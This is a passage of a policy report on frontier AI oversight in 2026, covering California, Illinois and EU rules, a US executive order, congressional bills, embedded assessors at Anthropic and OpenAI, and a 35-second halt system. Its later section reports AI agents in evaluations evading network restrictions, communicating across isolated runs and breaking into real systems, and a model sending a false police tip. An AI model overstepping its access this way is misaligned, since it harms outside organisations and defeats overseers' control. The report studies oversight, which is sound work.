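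Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and, unlike incident reports, could reveal that a company is ignoring its own framework before anything goes wrong.

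The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. SB 53's protection of employees who report dangers probably matters more than its fines, because these employees give the state a source of information that the company doesn't control, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did.

### The EU's reports on the riskiest models

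The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Unlike high-risk systems, these models need no conformity assessment. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

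These duties have applied since August 2025, but the law states them only in general terms. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains them in detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

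A company that has signed the safety chapter goes through these steps with a new model:

1. It confirms a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The Commission's AI Office receives a copy within five business days.
2. By the release date, it gives the AI Office a Model Report with test results, safeguards, reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable.
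3. It updates the report if something materially undermines those reasons, such as a new ability, a new use or a serious incident.

A company can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends a shorter report justifying the release. The AI Office may therefore not receive most of the evidence until people have been using the model for three weeks.

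The code is stricter about updates. Suppose a company plans to let a released model run its own programs, and finds that this makes the model much better at breaking into computers. If that undermines the original reasons for accepting the risk, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update its report before customers get the change. This resembles reassessment after a substantial modification, except that the company does the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to proceed.

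For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if no event has triggered one. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

To qualify for that status, the model must create no materially different risks and score no higher than the earlier model on simple tests of the relevant dangerous abilities. Its design and safeguards must also not differ in any known way that could be expected to raise the risk. The earlier model must have gone through the full process itself or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code normally requires. This is a sensible exemption for a smaller or cheaper variant, but it relies on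 simple tests to find the kind of unexpected difference that an outside evaluator might look for.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

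### Why regulate the company?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer as an organisation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest applying the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, such as $1 billion, instead of to models above a computing threshold.

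One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute, and a trained model can solve harder problems if it has longer to work on each one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends compute thresholds because governments often learn what a model can do only once it exists. But Belfield accepts that the case for them would weaken if better algorithms became a major source of progress.

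Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Poor security could let a foreign government steal an unreleased model, and staff may use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it. A rule that applies only at release would cover neither risk. Supervising the company also avoids repeating paperwork for every version, and it spares universities and start-ups that can't afford frontier research. Banking supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls instead of approving each loan.

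The state laws combine the two approaches by defining a large developer as one with both high revenue and a model above the computing threshold. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also favours limits on the development process, which auditors could check independently.

The main weakness of this approach is that a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. In its Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA found that appraising a developer couldn't replace the clinical and cybersecurity review of all moderate-risk devices. A spending limit would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument therefore supports supervising large developers more strongly than it supports never examining their models.

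### The case for approving each model

Others want regulators to approve frontier models as they approve drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on all three. American aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design separately from its production. Drug companies deal with the FDA at several stages, from early research to monitoring after sale, and AI regulators could likewise become involved before a model is finished. Nuclear operators need separate permission to build a reactor and to run it, and must include features that prevent accidents. A similar safeguard for AI might be keeping a model on computers with no outside connection.

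Belfield would introduce such controls gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and assess their risks, and might later need permission to start one. Regulators could then use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. If the results weren't good enough, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Companies that refused to take part wouldn't be allowed to collect enough advanced chips for a frontier model.

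The strongest argument for approval is that some harms can't be undone. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually act after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator following a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Waymo could update every affected car within weeks, but a company that publishes its model weights can't recall every copy. Approval that begins before training also addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that a check at release comes too late.

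The best argument against approving each model is that there is no agreed standard for showing that a frontier model is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier models. A reviewer can measure what share of clots a detector finds in a representative set of scans, but no comparable set exists for a model that people use for millions of purposes. The model's abilities may also depend on the wording of a request or the tools connected to it, so an approval could go out of date as soon as a customer connected a new tool.

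This reply also weakens the case for company frameworks. If scientists can't agree on a safe limit, a developer has no better basis than a regulator for choosing one, and it has a financial reason to choose a loose one. But a regulator's mistake would affect every developer and might take years to correct. Mark and Scher, who consider approval sound policy, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

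American law adds further obstacles. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency this power. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably doesn't protect model weights, and that an approval scheme could survive in court even if it did. But the precedents are unsettled. A federal appeals court considered whether software could count as speech in a 1990s case about licences for encryption code, but the Supreme Court never resolved the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start.

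The James Madison Institute objects that if a company can't earn money from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. This risk became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, then suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an AI security order a few hours before it was due to take place, over concerns that the order could slow American companies competing with China.

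Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It also directs them to design a voluntary framework by early August, under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government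 can help choose those partners.

The relevant section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorised it.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after release, so early access wasn't entirely new. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the new scheme could leave gaps if important developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The scheme also focuses on cybersecurity, so a model could pass its test and still be dangerous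 in other ways.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted outside the voluntary scheme and directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Lawfare, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't determine its users' nationality in real time. The United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips, but never to a model.

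*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and returned on 1 July. American customers lost access too, although the directive didn't require it.

Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the directive: a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation on foreign military intelligence. Both existed before the order, so the order's disclaimer did not block the directive. But according to another Lawfare article, using a model remotely may not count as an "export", because the model stays in the United States when someone abroad sends it a question and receives an answer.

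OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company accepted this as a temporary step but opposed making it the normal procedure. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. All this happened before the agencies' deadline for designing the voluntary framework.

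### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In a fuller account for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner considers the scheme voluntary in name only because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

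The Foundation for American Innovation is not an opponent of the administration, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as the start of an involuntary approval system.

The two interventions differed, however. The directive to Anthropic affected models already in use, which makes it closer to a product recall than to a licence. Only GPT-5.6 waited for clearance before its public release, and OpenAI could legally have refused. Conner's argument depends on the Anthropic directive having made refusal too risky for OpenAI. That is plausible, since losing its best models for 18 days would hurt any developer, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives.

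The system is also less predictable than ordinary licensing, such as FDA clearance, where a maker knows which legal standard it has to meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has kept it secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has early access. Conner warns that a president could use such a system to favour a political ally or punish a company. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company posed a risk to military supply chains.

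Conner would keep the government's power to restrict a dangerous model. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would meet most of the objections to the June directive while still letting officials act quickly.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, but three serious proposals were under discussion. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

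| Proposal | Who would test models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval of each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised by Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but a power to block dangerous models |

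The MONITOR Act comes closest to FDA-style approval, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall because it would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

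None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If one of the new bills passed, a developer might need federal permission for a model and still have to meet the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

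The AI Kill Switch Act would address emergencies without requiring models to be approved first. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). An order could stop a model running on the developer's computers, but it would be much less useful once other people had copied the weights.

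Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, a threshold much like California's definition of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

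These proposals will lapse and need to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027. Lieu wants the kill switch bill passed before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The administration is relying on promises for other safeguards. In September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding, so a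 company that missed these deadlines wouldn't break the law.

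## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, but two of the largest developers have already let in outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started working inside the company. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors can study models that the companies are still training, long before there is a product to approve, but they can't order the companies to stop anything.

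### What bank examiners can do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessors in a September essay and cited bank supervision as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Government examiners work on the premises of some large banks and follow their records throughout the year. An examiner who notices in March that losses on property loans are rising can ask for the loan files that week, instead of finding the problem in the annual accounts. An AI assessor could similarly follow a model through training and ask staff about an odd result while they still remember it.

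*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan leaves out. First, the supervisor's money comes from the state or a levy, so a bank can't cut it off after a disagreement. Second, the supervisor has a known sequence of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, it can act on its own authority to freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. It can also withdraw the bank's licence, though it uses the milder steps far more often.

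An outside assessor who finds a serious fault can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but can't order the company to act if it disagrees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't expel its examiners.

Legal powers don't help if nobody uses them. The Swiss supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

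### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR "employee-like access" and allows it to publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it made this arrangement because it can't publish all the evidence relevant to safety, some of which would help criminals or competitors. The assessors are supposed to examine the unpublished evidence and tell the public what it implies.

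Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. This is a change from the older terms, under which METR had begun a review that it published five days after the announcement. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication entirely, but it didn't use that right or redact anything.

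Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Medical device makers also pay their notified bodies, but governments designate those bodies, while no public authority designates AI assessors.

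METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first large assessment there, although it used the company's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. But few people outside this small field know how to assess a frontier model, so rules that strict could leave nobody to do the work.

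### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI later announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* give each assessor a narrower task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Ongoing and employee-like, for six people | Risk assessments, with redactions |
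| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its own researchers and software, working with OpenAI's staff | Some findings, though most are for OpenAI's researchers |
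| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records | One report on released models, with redactions |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which can also teach the model to cheat. METR can choose what to look for in the training run that OpenAI selected. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has also provisionally agreed to test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices but thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI.

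Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will start the pilot in early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

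Assessors also have limited access to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Under that rule, an employee with a complaint about a manager might well stay silent.

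Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence against it.

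OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

OpenAI may ask assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication, but it can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

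The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is more serious. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce's report. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee may press the company to act, but Transluce can't make it do so. None of the five arrangements gives the assessor the power to stop a release.

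### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In its first large assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. If the acceleration is large, Anthropic's models could gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. It took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, or about half a year's work for one person. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what METR examined: test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

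METR relied heavily on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

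METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Anthropic's own public risk report in August had been more reassuring, stating that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

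The public sentence was true, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the wrong impression because "less than two" could also mean 1.2. Only someone with the private figures could have pointed this out.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

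In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also found faults in an earlier report, Anthropic's February assessment of the same risk. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

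### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

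Anthropic's reason is credible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently and put the factor at 1.4, and the public cannot check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat this one in full.

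The public can't read the technical file behind a medical device's certificate, but the notified body that reviews the file can refuse the certificate. Assessors inside AI companies who lack such a power depend on public opinion to put pressure on the company, and redactions in their published reports weaken that pressure. A second assessor with the same access, working separately, would partly remedy this without revealing anything to competitors.

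### Harm before release

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that checks at release miss a company's internal use of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model used internally could interfere with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing a finished model.

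Events in 2026 showed that AI systems can cause harm before release. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and security evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a UN scientific panel, which concluded that stopping this incident doesn't show that people could control more capable systems.

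Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

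In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

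These incidents happened while companies were training, testing or using models internally. California's release-day report and the EU's Model Report would have come too late for some of them. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so its release review was long over when the model sent the tip. Oversight should therefore also be triggered by events such as the start of a large training run, the first internal use of a new model, or a decision to give a model internet access.

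Embedded assessors wouldn't necessarily have caught these problems sooner. OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. An outsider with the same logs might have missed it too. The reasonable argument for assessors is that they have no deadline to meet and may ask questions that a busy engineer puts off, but there is no evidence for this yet from any of the new arrangements.

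### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job is a piece of computing work, such as a training run or an evaluation. This safeguard is useful because a halt order achieves little if engineers have to find and shut down thousands of separate processes by hand.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Before that, a person or a monitoring program has to notice that something is wrong, someone has to understand what it means, and someone with authority has to decide to stop the work.

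| Step | OpenAI's 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| From the first visible signs to understanding them | About two months |
| From a halt order to the end of model output | Up to 35 seconds, with the new system |

Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. Even if OpenAI had had the new system in May, it would have made no difference until somebody decided to use it. A halt also cannot undo what a model has already done, such as sending a tip to the police. OpenAI could make the figure more informative by also publishing how long its staff take to notice planted problems in realistic drills. An outside assessor could plant these problems so that the staff on duty wouldn't know when to expect one.

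The 35-second figure also leaves open who may give the order. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors don't give them that power.

### A contract that lets an outsider stop work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outside assessors control. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, they define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or limit an action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. By this definition, an assessor who can only publish a report doesn't have control.

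The proposed contract would put an independent team inside each large developer, with the same access as employees. All participating companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisors. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. If that failed, one person on the team, who wouldn't report to the chief executive and whom the company couldn't dismiss, could stop three kinds of action:

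- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment

The third power would have applied to OpenAI's incident. A supervisor who learned of the unauthorised traffic in May could have asked a named manager to explain it within, say, three days, and stopped the agents if the answer was inadequate. Someone would still have had to see that the traffic mattered, but the company would have had a deadline for investigating it.

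The contract would also have to specify how much evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the company can appeal. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop. The company would have to publish any override, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Supervisors would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had supervised.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want two durations published for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. They are worried about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved important questions about the last one, but they don't claim that checking must be faster than building. METR's experience shows how review debt could build up, since its judgement on the models that Anthropic had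 on 15 July appeared about 16 weeks later, on 5 November.

The proposed independent body doesn't exist, and the stop would disadvantage any company that accepted it alone, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that it take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. For now, they ask companies only to publish who can stop what, the two durations, and the conditions a company must meet before its next major step. They base their case on theory and 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, which they call "principles, not proof". Three of the researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

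A company might also become less open with people who can halt its work. OpenAI already decides which employees its assessors may freely talk to, and it could shorten that list if a conversation might delay a training run worth billions of dollars. Bank examiners have both access and power because the law requires banks to grant them. Under a voluntary contract, assessors might have to give up some access to get power, or some power to get access.

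Rosenbacke and colleagues don't believe a contract can replace a statute. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and it is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company facing a stop that could set it back years might withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work to a country the contract doesn't cover. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could discourage this by making supervision a condition of doing business, but that would work only with companies willing to cooperate. For the others, Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude, the law will have to provide licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

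Utah's contract with Doctronic is stronger in this respect, because the state's ordinary medical licensing rules apply again if Doctronic breaks it. If an AI company left a supervision contract, no such rules would apply.

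## When supervision can replace up-front review

Some of the approaches described so far keep a first assessment of the product and replace later ones. The others let people use a product before anyone outside the company has fully assessed how it behaves, so they depend more on supervision to catch mistakes.

| Approach | Agreed before release | Watched in use | Who judges | Who can stop the system | Time saved | Evidence so far |
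|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First assessment kept* | | | | | | |
| EU AI Act, planned changes | Changes listed in the technical file | Whether the system still complies | The maker, or a notified body for some products | The maker; a notified body can suspend its certificate | A new assessment for each planned change | None; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| FDA change plans | Changes, tests and pass marks | Test results for each update, then performance | The FDA approves the plan; the maker judges each update | The maker; the FDA through the courts | A new application for each planned change | 5.4% of 794 AI devices had a plan |
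| Continuous auditing | Metrics, limits and test schedule | Automated test results | The maker, an auditor or a certification body | The maker; a certification body can revoke its certificate | None yet; it can't legally replace an assessment | Simulations and tests on stored hospital data |
| *First assessment shortened, omitted or not required* | | | | | | |
| Pre-Cert (as planned) | The developer's methods | Data from real use | The FDA | The FDA | None; every device still had an ordinary review | Nine companies, no published comparison |
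| TEMPO | Basic safety evidence, suggested goals | Patients' results | The FDA | The clinician; the FDA by resuming enforcement | The wait for authorisation | No published results |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Permitted drugs, three phases of review | Doctors' agreement, complaints, known harm | Doctronic's doctors and the state | The state or Doctronic | None in phase one | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
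| US driverless cars | Vehicle standards that don't test driving | Mainly crashes | The company, then NHTSA | The company; California's DMV; NHTSA through recalls | Approval of each software version | Fewer injury crashes in Waymo's studies, but also the school-bus fault |
| Frontier AI laws in California and the EU | The developer's own safety framework | Serious incidents; in the EU, also updated risk reports | The developer; in the EU, also the AI Office | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | The wait for approval | Too new to judge |
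| Assessors inside AI companies | Access and publishing terms | Models in training, company practices | The assessors | Only the company | None; they add a check | METR's reviews of Anthropic |

Nobody seems to have measured how much time any of these approaches saves. When an approach skips the first assessment, the supervisor has to find out whether the product works at all while people are already relying on it, rather than whether it still works as well as it did when it was assessed.

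### A simple model of delay and harm

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers to compare the harm from delaying a good update with the harm from releasing a bad one.

- *q* is the chance that the update has a serious defect that review would catch.
- *h* is the harm the defect does each day.
- *t* is the number of days it takes to detect the defect and stop it.
- *B* is the new version's benefit each day.
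- *D* is the number of days that review takes.

Releasing the update and monitoring it is better than reviewing it first when *q* × *h* × *t* is less than *B* × *D*. The left side is the expected harm from releasing without review, and the right side is the benefit people lose while they wait. Both sides must be in the same unit, such as days of illness.

Suppose that *q* is 0.05, *h* is 200, *B* is 10 and *D* is 90.

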